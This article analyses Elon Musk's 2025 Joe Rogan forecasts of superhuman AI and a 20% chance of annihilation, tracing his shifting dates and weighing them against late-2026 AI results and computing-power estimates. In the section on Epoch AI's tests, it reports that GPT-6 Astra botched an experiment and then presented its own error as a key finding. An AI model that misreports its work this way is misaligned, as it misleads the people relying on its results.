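# Elon Musk's 2025 forecasts on Joe Rogan: superintelligence by 2029–30 and a 20% chance of annihilation

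## What Musk said on the podcast and how it was received

On 28 February 2025, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said on the podcast *The Joe Rogan Experience* that AI would outdo even the cleverest person, perhaps in 2026 or 2027, and would surpass the whole of humanity put together by about 2029 or 2030. He gave a 20% chance that AI ends in "annihilation" and an 80% chance of a good outcome.

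Musk was an interested party. He ran xAI, an AI company he had founded in 2023 (SpaceX bought it in 2026), and he used the episode to promote its chatbot, Grok. He had also co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but had since fallen out with it and sued it. He told Rogan that he had wanted to start "the opposite of Google", which he thought was not paying enough attention to AI safety. He also held a government post. The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Sean Hannity of the Fox News Channel's "Sean Hannity Show"* (2025), a transcript from two weeks earlier, lists him as White House Senior Adviser. He worked on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's drive to cut federal staff, contracts and regulations.

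DOGE and politics took up most of episode 2281. Musk spoke about 16,500 words, according to Musk Wiki's *Joe Rogan #2281*, which collects his lines from a third-party transcript. The two dated forecasts take up two sentences. Musk gave the 20% figure more than two and a quarter hours in. According to Sportskeeda's *Executes you if you misgender someone*, Rogan had asked whether AI, "if harnessed correctly", could solve technical problems such as heat shields and materials science. Musk agreed that it could, put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, and added, "Only 20 percent chance of annihilation."

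### The wording

Musk said that AI was "trending toward" something "smarter than the smartest human", and he dated it to "maybe next year or a couple years". He was speaking in February 2025, so "next year" is 2026 and "a couple years" is 2027. The New York Times' *Social Security and Sex Robots*, which Deccan Herald also carried, reported this as "the next year or two", which is slightly shorter. Counted from the day of the episode, that period ends at the end of February 2027, while Musk's own words allow until the end of that year.

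He described the second milestone as "smarter than all humans combined, which frankly is around 2029 or 2030, probably". Musk had hedged the first forecast with "maybe" and this one with "probably", but Damian Reilly quoted the two sentences without either word that March in The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us*.

People who work on AI have names for two roughly similar milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do the full range of mental tasks a human can, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. AGI is usually placed first, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) calls it the forerunner to superintelligence. Musk used neither term in the two sentences, and his milestones don't match them neatly. A machine smarter than the smartest human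 would be past AGI on most definitions, since AGI requires only the range of human ability, not its peak. It might still fall short of superintelligence if its lead over the best humans were small. A machine smarter than everyone combined would be well beyond superintelligence.

The 20% figure is a P(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Axios points out that people who quote such numbers define "doom" differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. "Annihilation" sounds like extinction, but Musk went on to describe a bad outcome in which people survive, miserably, under an all-powerful "woke nanny AI", which as EssentiallySports quotes him might "execute you if you misgender someone". If 80% is the chance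 of a good outcome and 20% the chance of annihilation, the two add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for this third outcome. Either Musk was using "annihilation" loosely, for every very bad outcome, or he wasn't checking whether the probabilities added up. The loose usage seems likelier, since this was an aside late in a long conversation.

Musk gave no time limit for the annihilation and did not explain how it would happen, beyond an example of a machine that takes a badly chosen goal too literally. He mentioned a rough time frame of five to ten years a few weeks later, in an interview with Senator Ted Cruz that The Singju Post dates to 17 March 2025, when asked about annihilation by killer robots. He put the likelihood at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent".

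### What would settle the claims

Musk did not define "smarter" in his first forecast. He can't have meant winning at a single task, because computers have beaten the best humans at chess, for example, since the 1990s. That leaves at least two readings. On the weaker reading, the AI has to outdo any one human across the whole range of mental work taken together. Nobody is at once a leading lawyer, chemist and programmer, so an AI could pass this test and still lose to the leading lawyer on points of law. On the stronger reading, the AI has to match or beat the best specialist in nearly every field. Taken literally, "the smartest human" favours the weaker reading, but Musk's talk of AI as an existential risk fits the stronger one better, because an AI that any good specialist can still outwit in the specialist's own field is easier to keep in check.

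On the stronger reading, the forecast is right if, by the end of 2027, leading specialists cannot beat some AI system at almost any kind of mental work, including long, messy projects as well as exam questions. It is wrong if specialists in many fields can still do better. The weaker reading is harder to score than it looks, because someone has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. AI systems are strong in some areas and weak in others, so the result may depend on whether mathematics or running a business gets more weight.

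Musk gave a probability for annihilation but not for his dates. The words "maybe" and "trending toward" suggest that the dates are best guesses that could be early or late, so being off by a few months would not count much against them, but being off by several years would.

"Smarter than all humans combined" is even vaguer, because it isn't obvious how to add up people's intelligence. One way is to compare installed computing power, the total operations per second that the world's AI chips can perform, with an estimate of what one human brain computes multiplied by about eight billion. This can be calculated, but it is a poor measure of smartness. Chips have the same capacity whether they run good software or bad, so the forecast could come true in this sense without any machine being smarter than a child.

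The other way is to compare what gets done. AI would be smarter than all humans combined if AI systems, working on their own, produced better science, engineering and strategy than the whole of humanity could without them. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no separate humanity working without AI to compare them with. But people could observe whether human experts still add anything. The forecast would effectively have come true if, by the end of 2030, the best AI systems did intellectual work of every kind and adding a team of human experts no longer improved the result. It would have failed if such teams still caught serious mistakes or solved problems that the machines working together could not. Musk's use of the word "around" perhaps extends the deadline by a year.

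Musk's two milestones are two to four years apart. Someone might expect so short a gap because software can be copied. Once one system equals the best human, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and enough copies could start to rival humanity as a whole. But the copies share their blind spots. Eight billion people know different things and make different mistakes, and much of what humanity can do comes from people correcting one another. How far copying gets an AI towards the second milestone depends on how much of that variety the copies can reproduce.

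No one can score Musk's 20% forecast because he gave no deadline after which they could say the annihilation had not happened. Without a deadline, the figure is also consistent with very different levels of annual risk. A 20% risk spread evenly over five years is about 4.4% a year, while the same risk spread over the remaining 75 years of the century is about 0.3% a year.

Even with a deadline, one outcome could provide only weak evidence about whether 20% was the right number. Someone might start out thinking the true risk is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. Humanity's survival has a probability of 80% under the first figure and 98% under the second, so survival should move that person only from even odds to about 55% in favour of the lower figure. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to check the forecast. The number therefore has to be judged by the reasons behind it.

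Musk also told Rogan that the result would be "either super awesome or super bad" and that it was "not going to be something in the middle". Events could disprove this more easily than the forecast it accompanied. Musk would be wrong if machines were plainly smarter than people for many years and life went on with some gains and some losses.

### The reception

Rogan's programme can reach a very large audience. Musk's first appearance, in 2018, has had 69 million views on YouTube and is the most watched episode of the series, according to Async's *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a company blog post. The 2025 forecasts may not have reached as many people.

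The political press focused on subjects other than the AI forecasts. Axios' *Musk defends DOGE, slams AP in interview with Joe Rogan* (2025), a same-day report, covered DOGE, the Jeffrey Epstein files, Twitter and a dispute over the name of the Gulf of Mexico, but omitted the forecasts. The New York Times opened with Musk calling Social Security "the biggest Ponzi scheme of all time", a remark that Democrats immediately seized on. It reported all three AI claims in a single paragraph, under a heading about his "futurist beliefs" that also covered Mars. This emphasis was fair at the time, since a presidential adviser had just attacked the public pension system and Musk had made AI forecasts before.

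Neither Axios nor The New York Times mentioned that Musk had pushed back the date in the first forecast. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025.

Entertainment and sports sites picked out the stranger moments. The episode opened with Rogan and Musk trying out Grok's adult chat modes, and LADbible's *Elon Musk makes bizarre sex robots claim in new Joe Rogan podcast* (Earnshaw, 2025) led with Musk's guess that AI-powered sex robots were "less than five years" away. It did not mention his forecasts about superhuman intelligence. Sports sites, which follow Rogan because he commentates on mixed martial arts, focused on the nanny AI. Sportskeeda put the execution line in its headline and the 20% chance of annihilation in the body.

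EssentiallySports also reported on Reddit comments from Rogan's listeners, who were less interested in Musk's odds than in a question from Rogan. He had asked whether a logical and objective AI could draw up a plan for the country's problems, including the distribution of wealth, and Musk, the richest man in the world, had stayed silent. One listener commented that "Joe thinks AI is a genie".

Reilly gave the most pointed response to the forecasts themselves. He spends most of his column joking darkly about what the robots might want with human livers, but towards the end he asks how Musk can assign probabilities to any of this. He argues that if a machine will be smarter than all of humanity by the end of the decade, no human, including Musk, can second-guess it.

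Reilly's argument goes too far. In the same paragraph he predicts that people will have about as much influence over the future as apes or woodlice do now, which is a forecast about something he has just called unforeseeable. People can also often predict a result without predicting the steps. A weak chess player can say with some confidence that a grandmaster will win without knowing the moves in advance. But the player has thousands of earlier games to go on, and nobody has yet seen a machine smarter than all of humanity do anything. Reilly's question is therefore still a good objection to the precision of Musk's number, because without such a record it is hard to justify 20% over 5% or 50%.

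AI researchers seem to have paid little attention to the episode when it came out, and most of the discussion in February and March 2025 came from journalists and podcast listeners. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, later said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. His own guess is between 10% and 20%.

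## Musk's record of dates for the same two milestones

Musk had been predicting dates for superhuman AI for years before he spoke to Rogan. In 2017 he responded to a study that expected AI to outperform people at everything by 2060, saying it would happen much sooner, around 2030 to 2040 (Mehta, 2026, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*). At the end of May 2022 he tweeted to Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) paraphrases that tweet, so "most likely" may be its wording rather than Musk's.

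| When | Where | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Response to a study | 2030 to 2040 (better than humans at everything) | No date |
| May 2022 | Tweet to Jack Dorsey | 2029 (AGI) | No date |
| March 2024 | Post on X | 2025 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | Norges Bank interview | End of 2025 | Five years (2029) |
| October 2024 | Conference in Riyadh | A year or two (2025 or 2026) | About three years later (2028 or 2029) |
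| February 2025 | *The Joe Rogan Experience* | 2026 or 2027 | Around 2029 or 2030 |
| January 2026 | *Moonshots* podcast | 2026 (AGI) | 2030 |
| January 2026 | World Economic Forum, Davos | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 |
| April 2026 | Court testimony, Oakland | As soon as 2027 | No date |
| July 2026 | Interview with The Economist | No date | About five years (2031) |
| 31 August 2026 | Post on X | End of 2027 (digital work only) | No date |
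| September 2026 | Post on X | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest ("all fields") | No date |

### How far the dates moved

Musk's predicted dates got earlier until early 2024. That March, he responded to a clip from Rogan's podcast in which the futurist Ray Kurzweil repeated his 1999 forecast that AI would match any person by 2029. INQUIRER.net's *Elon Musk* (2024) quotes Musk's reply that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". That was four years earlier than the date he had given Dorsey. Mehta writes that Musk's timeline has kept shrinking and counts Davos as another step in that direction, but the dates Musk gave there were later than those he gave in 2024.

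In April 2024, Musk guessed in a conversation with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". Marcus quotes the passage at length in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. On 31 August 2026, nearly 29 months later, Musk gave the end of 2027. The date had moved by 24 months, so the wait had shrunk only from about 21 months to 16.

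The August 2026 claim is narrower than the earlier ones. Free Press Journal reported that Musk was replying to Guillermo Rauch, head of the software company Vercel. He limited the forecast to "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms)", which excludes nursing, plumbing and any science that requires physical lab work. The claim is still demanding for digital work, since he said AI would do all of it "at a superhuman level".

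Three weeks later he dropped the restriction. The AI researcher François Chollet had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this conservative and said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 "or maybe 2028, at the latest". Mehta notes that "beat" is ambiguous. If it means outperforming people, the wait Musk forecast was about 21 months in April 2024 and 15 to 27 months in September 2026, so it may not have shortened.

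Most of the delay in Musk's forecast came before the Rogan episode. By February 2025 he had moved the date from the end of 2025 to 2026 or 2027, and he named the same two years at Davos eleven months later, according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*. That spring, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he no longer mentioned 2026 and said AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027, according to an Associated Press account published in the Jamaica Gleaner as *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). The outer limit he gave Rogan held for almost nineteen months, until the September post extended it to 2028.

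Musk's forecast for the second milestone has stayed about five years away. He put it five years away in April 2024. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that it was "roughly five years" away, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews.AI's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Over the 27 months between those interviews, the implied date moved by the same amount, from spring 2029 to summer 2031. That shift is too large to put down to rounding, although "five years" is a round number and his answers vary from one occasion to the next. In January 2026 he was "confident" of 2030 on the *Moonshots* podcast, as Fortune reported, and said 2030 or 2031 at Davos.

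The slip is harder to explain because Musk's reasoning hasn't changed. In April 2024 he said that the AI hardware coming online was growing at least tenfold a year. In Riyadh that October he said AI was getting ten times better each year, and on *Moonshots* he again spoke of "a 10x improvement per year type thing". At that rate AI would have improved nearly 180-fold between the two interviews, yet the second milestone came no closer. Either the growth was slower than he said, or it does less than he assumed to help AI outthink humanity.

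He has also described that milestone in different ways. In April 2024 he said that the "sentient compute" of AI would exceed all humans, and Marcus asked what sentient compute was. Gizmodo reported that in the same talk he spoke of AI smarter than all humans working together with the help of computers, which is a much harder test. In the transcript of the 2026 interview, he speaks of AI exceeding "the sum of human intelligence", while Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported the claim as one about AI "compute", which is an easier test to meet.

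### The bets he did not take

Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who has predicted the limits of neural networks since 2001, has tried several times to get Musk to bet on his dates. In 2022 he drafted a $100,000 bet against AGI by 2029. To count as AGI, a system had to pass at least three of five tests, such as cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen or turning published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000. Musk did not respond.

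After the Norges Bank interview, Marcus offered to bet $1 million that AI would not surpass the smartest individual humans by the end of 2025. Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs ingk.com, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk again said nothing, and The Wall Street Journal got no reply when it asked his staff, according to Marcus.

The terms of the bet favoured the sceptics. Marcus took Musk to mean that AI would do any intellectual work any human can do, so he and Hankejh needed to find only one such task that the best humans could do and AI could not. His examples of things beyond AI included Nobel-calibre discoveries, but also babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, which few people would call intellectual work. Marcus conceded that he wouldn't have taken the bet in Musk's place either.

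Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because he had called his date a guess and a busy billionaire has reasons to ignore a public challenge whether or not he expects to win. He would have lost if he had accepted, since at Davos in January 2026 he still placed the milestone in the future. Marcus says he offered another $1 million against the August 2026 forecast and got no reply.

### The charge of self-interest

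Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, argues that Musk usually repeats an old prediction and "quietly" pushes the date back. He adds that the errors run in a "self-serving drive-up-his-stock direction" and that technology reporters seldom check the record before reporting the new date.

"Quietly" is fair for the August 2026 post, which didn't mention the date that had already passed. But Marcus compares 2025 with 2027 and skips the forecasts in between, which makes the revision look more recent than it was. Musk admitted in Riyadh that he is "often optimistic on timing", according to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*.

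Musk certainly has a financial motive for predicting early dates. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that his forecasts are often premature, especially for products he is trying to sell, and that he was then seeking investors for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. The sums are now far larger. SpaceX, a public company that owns xAI, has estimated its total potential market at $28.5 trillion. The blogger dshr (2026), in *Portents Of Doom*, derisively quotes figures that attribute $22.7 trillion of that, or about 70% of annual US output, to AI applications for businesses.

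In August 2026 SpaceX released a video of Musk telling its staff that AI would make up 99% of the company's value in five years. 龙玥 reported the speech for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *马斯克：AI收入下月将超越SpaceX全部其他业务*. Less than three weeks later Musk posted that AI would do anything digital by the end of 2027. Investors who believe this forecast have a reason to pay more for SpaceX shares.

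Some of his other timelines suit the company too. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that within 36 months space would be by far the cheapest place to put AI, which would benefit a business that launches rockets. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, answered "No" and cited a prediction market that put the chance at 19%.

However, Musk was worried about AI in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI and began selling a chatbot. Fortune (2022) reports that he called AI "our biggest existential threat" that year and said humanity had five to ten years until something dangerous happened. This is good evidence that his concern is sincere and that he has long predicted short timelines, but weaker evidence that money doesn't influence the dates he gives now.

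The timing of Musk's revisions doesn't show whether his commercial interests influenced them. He moved his date for the first milestone from 2029 to 2025 at some point between May 2022 and March 2024, and he founded xAI in that period. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT then, which gave even people with no commercial stake in AI a reason to expect faster progress.

Musk also says things that don't help his share price. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he conceded that Anthropic was ahead of everyone in AI and said, "I was clearly wrong". The most likely explanation for his forecasts is a mixture of real optimism and salesmanship. Both make his dates too early, so a reader can allow for the bias without knowing how much each contributes.

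### What a missed date says about the next one

Musk has clearly been wrong about one date for these two milestones, the end of 2025 for the first. None of his dates for the second has passed, and neither have the dates he gave in 2017 and 2022 for the first. If AI does become smarter than any human in 2027, the dates in those older forecasts will have been too late.

An arrival in 2027 would also make Musk's error look small, because his April 2024 guess would be off by two years and the study he disputed in 2017 by more than thirty. Kurzweil recalls that people at a Stanford conference on his forecast expected human-level AI to take a century. But Musk's guess would still be a poor prediction of the waiting time, since he expected about 21 months and the wait would be about 45. That difference matters to anyone who planned or invested based on his date.

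Other people have moved their dates too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that superintelligence might be coming soon, and that he hadn't thought so a year earlier. Bill Gates has admitted that AI is moving faster than he expected, but says nobody can know whether it will replace workers in one year or ten. But Kurzweil was still giving 2029 in 2024, 25 years after he first chose that date.

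Good forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but surprises come in both directions, so their revisions should sometimes bring the date closer and sometimes push it back. Since April 2024, Musk's revisions to the first milestone have only pushed it back. Other people can correct in advance for errors that predictable.

Musk's record elsewhere suggests where to expect errors. Morris lists self-driving Teslas, which Musk had promised for years; a Mars flight, which he first scheduled for 2024; and the Cybertruck, which came out more than two years late. Musk complains that the press ignores the times he finishes early. He told the Riyadh audience that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 11 months when it had expected about 18, and its Nevada factory in 18 months when it had expected two years. People already knew how to build factories, but nobody had yet made a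 car that could drive itself anywhere or a rocket that could take people to Mars. Superhuman AI is like the cars and rockets in this respect, although the data centres that run it are more like the factories.

Musk's record suggests that his forecasts add little evidence about timing. Someone who predicts every year that something is two years away will eventually be right if it ever happens. Musk's missed dates don't make 2027 less likely than if he had never named a date, because failed forecasts don't affect when the event happens.

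Readers can use the delay in Musk's earlier forecast to roughly correct his later one. In September 2026, more than 29 months after the Norges Bank interview, he still placed the first milestone in the future, so the wait had lasted at least 1.4 times as long as he had predicted. Stretching the 16 months of his August 2026 forecast by the same factor gives the middle of 2028. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single case, and it is more likely to be too early than too late because the first wait had not yet ended.

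## AI abilities and computing power measured against the two forecasts

The abilities of today's AI systems are better evidence about Musk's forecast of superintelligence by 2029–30 than the dates he predicted in the past. By December 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, but it still did much routine office work below the standard an employer expects.

### Results no human had reached

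On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller space within it into itself. The rotation of a globe, for example, keeps the points on its axis on the axis. Claude constructed a transformation of a Hilbert space that maps no such smaller space into itself.

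*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) credits an internal Claude model with the proof, and Anthropic's researchers with confirming it and improving the presentation. The auditors rebuilt the version written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and it passed three separate checking programs.

OpenAI's result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps to multiply two grids with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers got it down to just above 2.37, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026). An unnamed internal OpenAI model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026, and on 24 November OpenAI published a proof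 that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that researchers had long conjectured that the exponent could come down almost to 2, which such a proof would rule out. The Lean version of the proof passed two separate checking programs, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). With the new exponent, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

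The November paper names only OpenAI as its author, so it is unclear how much of the work humans did. Outside researchers helped make the October method understandable. Within weeks, Shpilka (2026) explained it to other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics with help from Claude, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

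These results are more impressive than a computer's win at chess, because nobody knew beforehand what a solution would look like or whether one was within reach. But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try many arguments and discard the ones that fail. A lawyer or a manager rarely gets such quick and certain feedback. Companies also have more reason to publicise the problems their models solve than the ones their models fail to solve.

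### Tests of ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to automate some of its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models on the criteria it would use to judge an employee, and a score of 100% meant that it could safely automate the task. In October 2026 the two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

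Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it, and the models may have earned their points on the easier parts, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that the work is two-thirds automated. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

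The next month Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the level of a competent employee. Epoch is one small organisation with exacting standards, and another employer might accept more of the output. Even so, a competent employee is far below the best specialist in each field.

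OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46% of the internal research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on models in training but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

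These figures are hard to compare with human performance. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably keep back many that they expect it to fail. But a human colleague wouldn't finish every task either, and without a human score nobody can say how far 46% is below human performance. The doubling in seven months is more informative, though researchers may also have become better at choosing suitable tasks.

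The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation, audio and web apps. Its 240 freelance projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare each AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the best agent, Claude Fable 5, a success rate of 15.8%, up from 2.5% for the best agent at the index's launch. Anthropic has since released better models, so the current rate is probably higher. But an agent passes by equalling one professional, while the stronger reading of Musk's forecast requires AI to match or beat the best.

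### Marcus's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, two months before the Rogan episode, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about how many of ten tasks AI could do by the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight. Marcus would then give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage would give $20,000. The judges can count a task that nobody has attempted if it would have been feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

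None of the tasks is physical. Ordinary adults can do four of them, two require an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot | General progress only | Probable |
| Answer questions about a new novel | General progress only | Probable |
| Write accurate obituaries of newspaper quality | Fewer invented facts | Probable |
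| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect score on unfamiliar puzzle games | Nearly there |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Fewer invented facts | Probable |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | OpenAI's agents fail most inference-code tasks | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books | No comparable result | Open |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | No comparable result | Open |
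| Make Nobel-quality discoveries | The mathematical results of autumn 2026 | Nearly there |
| Turn published proofs into a form software can check | Lean versions of long new proofs | Nearly there |

The evidence on games comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% and quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. Marcus could still object, because a commercial video game is much longer and more varied.

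He could also object to the other two strong entries. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery of Nobel quality. The AI also has to convert proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics without a single failure, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic chose which proofs to formalise.

The evidence on obituaries and legal briefs is weaker. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in Anthropic's newest model are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, the invented facts that spoiled earlier systems' writing. This is one experienced user's impression, and it doesn't show that the model is reliable enough for legal briefs, where every citation must be real.

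If the judges accept all seven tasks marked "nearly there" or "probable", Brundage needs one more from the code, book and screenplay tasks. The code task looks most likely because software can be tested and fixed, but "reliably" and "bug-free" set a high standard. The bet is much closer than it looked in January 2025, when the 54 forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

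A win for Brundage would support the weaker reading of Musk's forecast, that an AI will outdo any one person overall, because no person could do eight of these ten tasks at the required level. A win would not establish the stronger reading, since the best novelists and lawyers might still be better than the AI.

AI already beats every human at some tasks, now including parts of research mathematics, but not at everything that can be done on a computer. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, a lower bar than Musk's, and he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" there. Progress has been fast enough that AI could meet ordinary professional standards in much computer work by the end of 2027. It looks unlikely to match the best specialists in nearly every field by then, because its remaining failures are in open-ended work, where it is hardest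 to tell a system what it did wrong.

### What "all humans combined" could mean

Musk's second forecast could refer to total computing, to total useful work, or to solving problems that humanity together cannot solve.

Musk usually seems to mean total computing. In 2024 he used the phrase "sentient compute", and in February 2026 he asked how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological. In the same conversation, which Patel published in full as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in "five or six years", meaning 2031 or 2032.

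A petawatt is a unit of power, and taking it literally makes the test too easy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.2 billion brains use about 164 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of one petawatt. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts. AI would need about seven times as much electricity to overtake humanity on this measure, and inefficient chips would get it there sooner than efficient ones.

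Useful work is a better measure, and AI is well behind on it. If the best agent can replace the freelancer on only about one project in six, running more copies produces more of the work it can already do but doesn't help with the other five.

The autumn's theorems don't show that AI meets the third definition, even though humans had failed to prove them. Only a small number of specialists work on a problem such as the invariant subspace problem, and they have other things to do. AI outdid their efforts so far, which is a smaller achievement than outdoing everything that eight billion people could manage together if they made it a priority.

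### When the computing power would be equal

The computing version can at least be calculated. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain's performance, given the right software. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second.

AI's total computing power can be roughly estimated from the power figures in the Patel interview. Musk said that a gigawatt supports about 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips once cooling and spare capacity are included, so 20 to 25 gigawatts would run roughly 7 to 8 million of them. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used to train AI, for a total of about 2 × 10²² operations per second. That is equivalent to 20 million human brains, and humanity's total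 is about 410 times larger.

The crossing date depends on how fast the total grows. Musk has spoken of tenfold growth a year, but Epoch AI's tracking of chip sales suggests a rate closer to threefold. A 410-fold increase takes 2.6 years at tenfold growth and 5.5 years at threefold, so AI would draw level in autumn 2028 or summer 2031, counting from February 2026.

Carlsmith treated figures a hundred times lower or higher than his estimate as plausible. Each hundredfold change moves the date by two years if computing power grows tenfold a year, and by about four years if it grows threefold.

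| Operations per second in one brain | Crossing at tenfold growth | Crossing at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2026 | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2028 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2030 | 2035 |

The rough total for AI matters much less, because an error of a factor of two would move the dates by eight months at most.

With Carlsmith's central figure, computing power would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year to meet Musk's date of 2030, only slightly faster than the recent pace. His second forecast is therefore reasonable if he means computing power. It doesn't require the tenfold growth he has often claimed, which would fulfil the forecast before 2030.

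The obstacles Musk himself describes also make tenfold growth hard to believe. He told Patel that electricity output outside China is nearly flat, that gas turbines are sold out through 2030, and that a new chip factory takes about five years to reach full production. With today's chips, a 410-fold increase would use 8,000 to 10,000 gigawatts, at least 16 times the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce that, but would probably still require an enormous building programme.

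Musk's solution is to put the chips in orbit, where he expects to add a few hundred gigawatts a year by 2031. Patel worked out that even 100 gigawatts would take around 10,000 launches of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, or more than one an hour for a year. If the orbital plan is late and power on the ground stays scarce, even threefold growth may not last until 2031.

### Why equal computing is not equal intelligence

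The same arithmetic gives an absurd answer for one person. One GB300 chip performs as many operations as two and a half brains on Carlsmith's central estimate, and by this measure Nvidia's earlier chips had reached Musk's first milestone before he spoke to Rogan. Nobody thinks one chip can replace two scientists, because no one has written software that gets a person's full range of ability out of that much computing power.

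Similarly, the lowest brain estimate in the table, combined with tenfold growth, implies that AI would overtake humanity in autumn 2026, even though the best models were still failing Epoch's office tasks then.

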